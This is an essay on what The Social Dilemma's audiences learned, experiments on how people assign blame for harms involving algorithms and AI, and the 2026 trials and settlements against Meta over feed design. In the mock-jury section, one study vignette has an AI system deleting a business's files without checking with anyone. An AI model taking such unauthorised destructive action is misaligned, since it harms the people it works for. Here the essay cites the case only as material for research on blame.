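John Naughton defended *The Social Dilemma* by arguing that interviews alone wouldn't reach people who are hooked on the product, while Irina Raicu worried that the three men in the control room would mislead people. Researchers could test both claims by showing some people the film as released and others a cut without the control room, then comparing what each group understood and whom they blamed. Nobody seems to have published such a study. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from experiments in which people read about AI instead of watching a film.

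### What the viewing figures count

Netflix reported that 38 million households watched the film in its first four weeks. At the time, it counted any household that had played a title for two minutes, so the figure could include households that stopped before the three men appear. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* puts the audience by 2025 at more than 100 million people in 190 countries. The Center worked with Orlowski on the film and doesn't explain its estimate. The estimate is believable, though, because 2.6 viewers in each of those 38 million households would already make about 99 million.

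These figures show that a film about ranking software could attract a large audience, but they don't measure what viewers learned. The acted scenes may have helped draw that audience. Many people knew little about such software. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites an early study in which more than half of 40 Facebook users didn't know that software selected the posts in their News Feed, and a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know what the "Not interested" button was for. In a Norwegian survey summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), 41% of people reported no awareness of algorithms and another 21% reported low awareness.

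By 2025, some young people knew a good deal about how recommendation algorithms work. Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19 about screenshots from their own TikTok and Instagram feeds. One 17-year-old described the software as "some form of mathematical calculation" that selects videos to keep you engaged for longer. This is a good short description of a ranker, and it doesn't portray the software as a person. We can't safely credit the film for this understanding, because most of these teenagers had learned by experimenting with their feeds, and some had help from school or a relative who knew about technology.

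The Swaddle's *The Social Dilemma told us what we already knew* asked why a film that repeated years of headlines had still shocked people. It may have changed how viewers felt more than what they knew, which is roughly what Orlowski wanted. It is unclear whether the feeling lasted. About a month after the release, Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia project about life online, followed up on viewers' promises on Twitter to delete their accounts. It found people struggling to give up something they used to keep up with friends and family. This was an informal look at Twitter threads and the writer's friends, so it can't show how many people quit.

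Trials of a different documentary, about eating meat, suggest treating such promises with caution. In one experiment in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, viewers came away much more determined to eat less meat. In another, with similar participants, the film had little if any effect on what people said they had eaten 12 days later. The researchers suspect that the intentions didn't last, or that viewers gave the answer they thought was expected.

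### Seven students in West Java

The most detailed study of the film's viewers is *Analisis resepsi dampak negatif media sosial dalam film The Social Dilemma* (Yogayama, Indriani and Syuderajat, 2024), which is based on interviews with only seven students at an Indonesian high school in late 2022. The researchers chose students with a range of scores on a test of social media addiction. They used an interview with Orlowski to work out what he meant by certain acted scenes, then asked whether each student accepted that meaning.

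| What the scene was meant to convey | Accepted | Partly accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media is designed to be addictive (Ben on his phone in class) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It separates people from their families (the dinner) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| It takes away teenagers' sense of who they are (Isla and the comment) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| People get bored without it (Ben in his room) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidding it makes people want it more (Ben gives in) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

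(The article's abstract gives 11 partial acceptances and five rejections in all, but the scene-by-scene counts add up to 12 and four.)

The students agreed most readily about boredom, which they had all felt after a few days without a phone. They agreed least with the film's main argument, that social media is designed to be addictive. One student thought the user was 60% responsible and social media 40%. Another said that anyone with self-control wouldn't become dependent.

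The control room is the film's most vivid attempt to show that Ben's lack of self-control isn't the only problem. Either it hadn't persuaded these students or they had their own reasons for resisting it. The interviews can't show which, because the researchers asked about Ben and his family but not about the three men. They also had no comparison group of students who hadn't seen the film. Yogayama and colleagues mention a 2022 audience study in which only about 12% disagreed with the film's message, but people can endorse a message as broad as "social media has harmful effects" without knowing how a feed works.

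### A tool, an artist and a "smart engine"

Critics of personification fear that it helps companies avoid blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, warns that people who say "the AI decided" may start blaming the AI, and that companies could take advantage by attributing failures to it. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

The best-known study began with a computer-generated portrait that the auction house Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018, after announcing that it was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective, which had apparently reused code that 19-year-old Robbie Barrat had put online. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) had about 320 people read a story about a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool used by an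 artist, and the other described it as an artist that acted independently.

People who read about the AI artist held the AI and the technologist who created its learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less so. They also assigned the technologist a larger share of the prize money or the fine. The human-like description moved responsibility from the person who used the software to the person who made it.

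In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of recommender systems and large language models. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of journalism about one of the two, which described the systems in either human-like or plainer terms. The human-like version called recommenders "smart engines" that influence what you buy and watch, while the plainer version called them sets of algorithms that companies use to influence you. Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms.

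The wording made little or no difference, and naming companies as the ones doing the influencing didn't noticeably turn readers against them. For the articles about recommenders, Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", favored no effect on how much readers blamed the developer, blamed the AI, or feared losing control of it.

Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI, to check that reading could change people's minds in a single session. These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the blame they assigned to users and developers hardly changed. This suggests that a film like Orlowski's can alarm an audience without giving them a clearer idea of who is responsible.

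The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues changed the wording and kept the facts the same. Epstein and colleagues changed both, since their AI artist also did more by itself, and they say they can't tell which change mattered. The control room is closer to the second experiment because Orlowski also changes what the algorithm appears to do, by showing somebody having the idea of telling Ben about his former girlfriend. If what an AI appears to do affects blame more than the language does, these scenes could have a larger effect than any magazine article, and that effect would come from the part of the story Orlowski invented.

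It is harder to predict where the blame would go. In the painting experiment, blame shifted from the person who used the software to the person who wrote it. At Facebook both work for the same company, so the company might still be blamed. But viewers might become angrier with the engineers, many of whom appear in the film regretting what they built, and less angry with the executives who set the targets. All of this is extrapolation from short texts, one of them about art, to a 94-minute film with ominous music.

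### Where the blame goes when the men leave

A viewer who blames the three men eventually has to remember that they don't exist. An experiment with mock jurors gives some idea of what might happen next. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans short accounts of harm involving AI, such as a system leaking a confidential manuscript or deleting a business's files. Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the 100% again without it.

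Just over a third of the jurors had blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. Once they had to move that blame, they often didn't give it to the company. Three jurors who started with identical answers about the manuscript ended up far apart:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
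| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror shifted all the AI's blame to the company. The second divided it in proportion to the original answers. The third blamed the company less than before, as if removing the AI had weakened the case against its owner. Blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, if every answer like the second juror's is counted as a shift, and in as few as 27% by stricter counts.

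Ben is both the user and the victim. If a viewer thought about his story as the third juror thought about the manuscript, removing the men would raise Ben's share from 45% to 70%, and he would look like a boy who should have put his phone down. Several of the Indonesian students said something close to this about self-control, and it is the conclusion Orlowski was trying to prevent.

However, personification may not be what makes people blame a machine. Nguyen and colleagues asked the jurors how far they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan, or feel pain and pleasure. The answers correlated only weakly with how much they blamed the AI (0.12 and 0.11). One juror gave an AI most of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", which is a complaint about what it did. People also don't necessarily blame an AI as they would a person.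 In one condition of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), where a human and an AI both contributed to a bad outcome, participants gave the human an average blame rating of 94 and the AI 25.

Researchers could ask a film audience the same questions. If 36% of viewers who saw a version without the control room blamed the software itself, about 380 viewers per version would usually be enough to detect a rise to 46% among those who saw the three men. That would be a smaller study than the one Hou and colleagues ran.

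### Theories that people can use

People were already imagining algorithms with personalities before Orlowski's film. In 2019, Eva Wu, Emily Pedersen and Niloufar Salehi described how YouTube creators pictured the site's algorithm as an agent, a gatekeeper or a drug dealer. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) describes the dealer as keeping viewers addicted, which is roughly the part Vincent Kartheiser plays. A hit film gives millions of people the same story to tell about an algorithm, and Schellewald argues in *Theorizing stories about algorithms* that ordinary users form and maintain their picture of TikTok's algorithm partly by telling one another stories about it.

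If people already personify feeds, critics can't blame the habit entirely on Orlowski's control room, and he can't claim that audiences needed it to give the algorithm a human face.

A folk theory can be useful without being accurate if it leads people to do things that work. Some TikTok users suspect that the algorithm knows them better than they know themselves. Anyone who believes this may take a run of sad videos as a diagnosis, when it may only reflect a few pauses while scrolling. A 19-year-old told Winstone and colleagues how hesitating over a couple of videos that matched a low mood could make a feed "spiral". The belief also misleads people about how to object. Someone who knew you well would not take an angry comment as a request for similar content, but the teenagers in the study had noticed that commenting in disagreement or concern brought them more of it.

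In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm, and then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did well when the algorithm followed an idea that was familiar, that they could hold in mind as a single concept, and that they applied in the same way as the software. If any of these conditions was missing, they did little better than chance. Complexity wasn't the obstacle, since people could predict some rankings made by large language models but failed with some that only counted words.

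By that standard, "it wants to keep me here" is half of a good theory. It is familiar and easy to keep in mind, but people who use it to predict a feed have to guess what will keep them there, while the software estimates this from the behavior of thousands of strangers, which they have never seen. The control room scenes show both the simple idea and the doppelgangers, who are the reason viewers can't apply it reliably.

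There may be better ways to teach people about a feed than giving it a face. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users and found ten folk theories about the feed. They also let users try an interface with visible hints about what the software was doing, and the users quickly developed theories from the hints and made plans based on them. A film can't let viewers experiment with their own feeds, but it could show someone doing so.

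Even a correct theory of how the algorithm works may not help users much. The British teenagers mostly understood that their behavior trained their feeds, and they used the "not interested" button, blocked accounts and scrolled quickly past things that upset them. They found this slow and unreliable, because what they had watched before kept coming back. Some left the app when nothing else seemed enough, but this often cut them off from their friends' conversations, and the app's design tended to draw them back even from a planned break. These were 27 volunteers, some of them recruited through mental health organizations, so other teenagers may have an easier time. Still, although the control room misrepresents the machinery, it is fair in showing one boy as badly outmatched.

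### What moved the attorneys general

The Center for Humane Technology's boldest claim is that the 42 state attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 "directly cited" *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst. The Center gives no source, and its web page looks unfinished. It says the film has activated organizers including a parents' group "and TK", where "TK" is a journalist's placeholder for missing text.

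Officials explained the lawsuit differently at the time. The federal case was filed jointly by 33 attorneys general on October 24. Miller (2023), in *State Attorneys General Sue Meta Over Harms to Children and Teens*, traces it to an investigation that began in 2021 after the company announced a version of Instagram for children. The Colorado Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* also dates their joint work from 2021. The California Attorney General's announcement cites evidence from former Meta employees and an internal document that The Wall Street Journal had published, and does not mention the film when describing that evidence.

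The nearest thing to support for the Center's claim may be a slip of the tongue. In PBS NewsHour's *Dozens of states sue Meta*, Colorado attorney general Phil Weiser says that he and his colleagues were already worried in the summer of 2021, and that their work sped up after Frances Haugen's testimony and "the documentary she released". He most likely meant the documents, since Haugen released documents, not a documentary, and *The Social Dilemma* had come out a year before she testified.

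The film may still have had some influence. It reached a huge audience about a year before the investigation began, and some of the attorneys general or their staff had probably seen it. A lawyer may well have cited it in the filings. But a film can help popularize a subject without prompting a lawsuit, and the officials themselves mostly credit Instagram's plans for children and Haugen. The Center also says that policymakers "routinely" refer to the film when they restrict phones in schools or regulate app design, but again it doesn't name any.

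The film's influence on later documentaries is easier to believe. Harris appears again in *The AI Doc* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, which also combines interviews about a technology with a story about a family. This time the family is real. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, answer questions on camera, whereas Orlowski's film had no current Facebook employees and used an actor in their place.

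## 2023 to 2026: Juries and The Social Reckoning turn back to people and design choices

Jeff Orlowski could only invite Facebook's executives to appear in *The Social Dilemma*, but a court can order them to testify and make the company hand over its files. A court can't put an algorithm on trial because software has no legal duties or money, so anyone who sues over a feed has to show that a company did something wrong.

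American plaintiffs also have to overcome Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If Isla sued Instagram over the comment about her ears, she would almost certainly lose, because another user wrote it. Her lawyers would have a better chance if they sued over something the company built.

Parents had some early success with this approach in 2021, when a federal appeals court let them sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a car that went faster than 100 miles an hour while one of them was using the filter. The parents argued that Snap should have known what young drivers would do with a speedometer they could show their friends. Their complaint wasn't about anything a user had posted.

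New Mexico took the same approach when it sued Meta in 2023. In a briefing for state legislators, the state's Department of Justice explains that it deliberately targeted the company's conduct "in designing and maintaining its products" rather than suing Meta as a publisher.

### What the lawyers blame

The lawsuits concentrate on a handful of features:

| Feature | What it does | The complaint |
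|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Loads more posts before the user reaches the end | It takes away a natural place to stop |
| Autoplay | Starts a video without a tap | People watch for longer and with less intention |
| Notifications | Call the user back to the app | They interrupt school and sleep |
| Like counts | Show how many people approved of a post | They encourage children to compare themselves with others |
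| Snapstreaks | Count the days in a row that two friends have exchanged messages | Children feel they have to come back every day |
| Recommendations | Choose posts by predicted engagement | They favor whatever is hardest to put down |

Somebody at a company approved each of these, usually for every user at once. Ben's lawyers could ask who decided to send teenagers who had stopped using the app whatever notification was most likely to bring them back, and what that person knew about the effects. They wouldn't need to prove that anyone wanted to upset Ben about Ana.

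A company can be liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it meant no harm. Its knowledge still matters, because it must warn people about dangers it knows of or should know of. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. To get them from a corporation, a plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it.

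Internal evidence is therefore valuable. Newspapers published much of it in 2021 from documents Frances Haugen disclosed, and plaintiffs have since obtained more. Filings in related federal cases, made public in November 2025, describe Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs say the company buried the result. Meta says the method was flawed.

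Meta's objection to the method is reasonable, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. But the study can still be good evidence that the company had been warned, even if it is weak evidence of harm. A careful company would normally respond to a flawed study by running a better one.

Former employees can explain what Meta was trying to achieve. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, testified at a trial in Oakland in August 2026. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), he said Meta's designers concentrated on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of users' well-being. He said of Meta that "they are not going to make any money" if people step away from the product.

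### Two verdicts in two days

After a trial that began on February 2, 2026, the New Mexico jury found on March 24 that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, the total was $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. The jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram.

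A Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube the next day. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to Scientific American, the jury found that the companies had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks. YouTube had argued that it wasn't social media. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

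The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, though not necessarily the only cause. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, or about $6 million every sixteen minutes, so the verdict matters more as a test for thousands of similar lawsuits than for the money.

In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, more than a third of participants assigned some fault to an AI when they had the option. Real jurors don't have that option, and Kaley's jury blamed the companies.

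Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial on June 9. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed on July 13, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither company had yet filed its full arguments.

### A factory and its pollution

In May, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second phase of the trial, without a jury, to decide what Meta should do about the harm. He ruled on August 6 that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. He compared the platforms to factories, with content as their product and harm to children as their pollution (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*).

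A polluting factory is a better image of a feed than three men in a control room. The factory's owner doesn't want smoke and has nothing against the neighbors, but still chooses to keep running the furnace. The comparison is imperfect because a factory can often fit a filter and make the same goods, while on a feed the same accurate prediction can produce both the engagement and the harm.

Biedscheid did describe the platforms as having a purpose, writing that they were a nuisance "because their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that hurt teenagers, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. This is an ordinary way to talk about a product, whose purpose comes from the people who designed it.

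He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, barriers between children and adults they don't know, and hidden like counts on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise. Users under 18 may spend at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day, so a fairly heavy user might not have to cut back.

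The judge condemned Meta for optimizing engagement but left infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations alone, though they do most of the optimizing. The New Mexico radio station KANW (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't order changes to them. He also noted that the whole industry uses these features, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

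The order applies only to children in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline. The company said it would appeal.

### The states settle

A larger case reached trial in Oakland on August 18. By then 29 states were suing Meta together, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow when Meta settled on August 26.

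Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if other major social media companies agree to comparable protections for young people, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum averages about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. In return for the extra $5 billion, Meta would have its rivals working under similar limits, which addresses Biedscheid's worry about singling out one company.

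Under the proposed terms, which need a court's approval, Meta would impose a daily time limit and pauses on young users. It would also stop push notifications during weekday school hours, limit like counts, and do more to keep material about eating disorders and self-harm away from children. These terms would change the feed more than Biedscheid's order does, but Ortutay and Chan don't report any change to what the ranking system maximizes.

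The settlement doesn't affect the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on October 28. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* describes two young plaintiffs who objected to endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, among other things. Meta settled with one of them, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, before jury selection ended. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both on November 2, which ended the trial.

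Meta's most expensive defeat of the year was over the Cambridge Analytica data and had little to do with feeds. In September, another New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, according to Schuettler's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026). The maximum penalty was about $215 billion. On October 21, a judge set it at $25 billion, or roughly $580 per violation, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

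The same jury decided that the state hadn't proved Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise about data than that it misled people about what was in billions of posts.

### Instagram with nothing but drying paint

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, calls Meta a terrible company. But in the site's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he argues that the March verdicts could make Section 230 useless. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would get addicted or sue, he argues, so the harm must come from the content. In his view, "design" is just a new name for how a website presents other people's posts.

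Masnick quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and publication decisions "illusory". Search engines rank results and forums sort threads. If lawyers can call that product design, they can sue a small forum as well as Meta, and the small forum can't afford five weeks in court.

The example of drying paint shows that content is necessary for the harm, but not that design contributes nothing. It helps to keep the videos the same and change the design instead. Suppose that after each video a boy has a 90% chance of watching another if it starts by itself, and an 80% chance if he has to press a button. The average number he watches in a sitting is

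$$\frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

The five extra videos are due to autoplay, whatever they contain. Kaley's lawyers made a similar argument about longer and less intentional use.

Goldman's objection is much stronger against claims about recommendations than against claims about autoplay, which can be made without reference to what the videos say. Ranking claims usually depend on the content. Someone who sues because a feed put dieting videos at the top, for example, is complaining about the choice of videos, and choosing what to put at the top is what an editor does.

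That defense depends on a person having made the editorial decision. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they apply their own standards to a feed. It did not decide whether this also applies to "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person has made any expressive choice when software shows users whatever it calculates they will like. A company that wants the First Amendment to protect its ranking therefore has a reason to insist that people make the choices behind it.

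If it succeeds, it may lose some of its other protection. Also in 2024, a federal appeals court heard a case about a ten-year-old girl who died imitating a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 covers only other people's speech. Other courts may not agree, but it is hard to see why a company should be able to claim its choice of posts as free speech and then, when sued, say the posts came from strangers.

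### Whether the harm is real

Masnick also writes that the products "supposedly" harmed Kaley, and the research on harm is uncertain. Studies of social media and mental health mostly find small or disputed average effects, and hardly any isolate a single feature. Scientific American cites research comparing social media's addictive effect to that of gambling, but also evidence that moderate users have higher well-being than non-users.

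An average can't prove or rule out harm to one person. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 girls would be depressed without a feature and 110 are depressed with it. The feature has harmed ten girls in every 1,000, which is serious across a country. But a randomly chosen girl from the 110 has only a one-in-eleven chance of being among those ten. For that chance to exceed one half, the feature would have to more than double the rate of depression. A jury therefore needs other evidence about the plaintiff, such as how she used the app and what else was going wrong in her life. Jurors who have spent five weeks hearing about one unhappy young woman may also find it hard to give enough weight to a statistic that casts doubt on her claim.

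Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features are worst for children. She expects the evidence for each feature to look weaker on its own, because the combination is what matters. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed that Biedscheid had spared autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, which she thinks play a very important role in problematic use.

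Livingstone's point is plausible, but it creates a problem for the plaintiffs as well as for Meta. If only the combination of features causes harm, a court that bans them one at a time may accomplish little, and a company can argue that nobody has proved any single feature harmful.

*Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) defends the New Mexico ruling as a landmark because it was the first time a court had found a social media platform to be a public nuisance. Nathaniel Lubin was an expert witness in the case, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Still, a nuisance claim suits the evidence better than Kaley's claim does. The state had to show that Meta contributed significantly to a problem across New Mexico, but didn't have to identify which ten of the 110 girls Meta had harmed.

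Masnick's worry about ranking and small websites seems justified, but he seems wrong to treat every feature as editing. For example, a court could enforce a rule against sending twelve-year-olds notifications at two in the morning without reading the notifications.

### Sorkin's whistleblower

Aaron Sorkin wrote *The Social Network* (2010), which tells the story of Facebook's founding through the lawsuits that followed. He also wrote and directed *The Social Reckoning*, which Sony released in October 2026. Mikey Madison plays Frances Haugen, and Jeremy Allen White plays Jeff Horwitz, the Wall Street Journal reporter who worked with her documents. Jeremy Strong replaces Jesse Eisenberg as Zuckerberg.

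Sorkin said in April 2024, at a live recording of the podcast *The Town*, that he blamed Facebook for the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He said the company had been "tuning its algorithm to promote the most divisive material possible" because such material raises engagement. He thought Zuckerberg could choose integrity over growth by changing a one to a zero.

The part about the numbers is close to the truth, since Facebook's weights are numbers and engineers changed some of them within days of the 2020 election. The first part puts the intention in the wrong place, as the three men do, even though this story has a real chief executive in it. Zuckerberg's staff tuned the feed for comments and reshares, and the success of divisive posts was a side effect that nobody had to want. The company still deserves blame for what it did after learning this.

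Judging by *The Social Reckoning Has Aaron Sorkin Out of His Depth* (Goldberg, 2026), the film's main revelation about ranking is that websites enrage people to get more engagement. Goldberg compares Sorkin to an elderly relative who sends you a link to a story you heard ten years ago. He also calls the film tedious and sexist, and wishes it had the wider view of *The Social Network*, which treated Facebook's success as part of a shift from old power to new.

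His complaint about old news is partly fair. The Journal had published the documents five years earlier, and by 2026 ordinary teenagers could describe what a feed maximizes. Fewer people could explain how the weight a feed gives comments changes what a political party posts, and a film could still have surprised them by showing it.

Eileen Jones raises a different objection in Jacobin's *The Social Reckoning Needed David Fincher* (2026). She calls *The Social Reckoning* "a political film that insists it has no politics" and suggests that audiences stayed home because they had noticed this contradiction.

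*The Social Reckoning* cost $30 million and took $5.5 million in its opening weekend in the United States, below Sony's already low forecast, according to figures quoted by Siegler (2026) in *The Box Office Reckoning*. *The Social Network* had opened with $22 million and went on to make $224 million worldwide. Scott (2026), in *5 Reasons Why The Social Reckoning Flopped At The Box Office*, didn't expect the newer film to recover much.

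At around $12 a ticket, $5.5 million in ticket sales is roughly 460,000 people. *The Social Dilemma* reached 38 million households in four weeks, by Netflix's generous count. Netflix's subscribers could watch at home for no extra charge, so the comparison doesn't show that audiences prefer an imaginary algorithm to a real executive. But the ticket sales are too low to support the claim that a human story was enough by itself to bring people in.

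### What a person is needed for

Courts and screenwriters both need someone who knew about the problem, but for different reasons. A lawyer needs a person who was warned and had the authority to act, because that turns a bad outcome into a breach of duty. Sorkin needs characters who can make choices on screen, which a weight of 30 in an algorithm can't do. Haugen can decide to copy a document, and Horwitz can decide to print it.

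Haugen's files are useful to both lawyers and screenwriters because they record people arguing about numbers. The 2020 memo about Zuckerberg's reluctance to give up interactions, for example, can serve as evidence of what the company knew and as the basis for a scene.

Lawsuits and films both work badly for harm spread thinly over many people. If a feed makes 100 million people slightly colder toward the other party, none of them has an injury worth suing over, and a film about one of them would have little drama. Sorkin chose January 6 as his example, which is dramatic but had many causes besides Facebook. The child-safety cases have focused on children rather than political hostility. Courts recognize children's injuries, and the law already treats children as needing protection.

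A trial also largely leaves out the people who supply the angry posts and the millions whose taps trained the software. If they come up at all, it is as reasons to reduce the company's share of the fault. A settlement can also end the questioning before the most important witness testifies, and Zuckerberg never testified in Oakland. About six weeks later, Strong was playing him in cinemas, giving answers that Sorkin had written.
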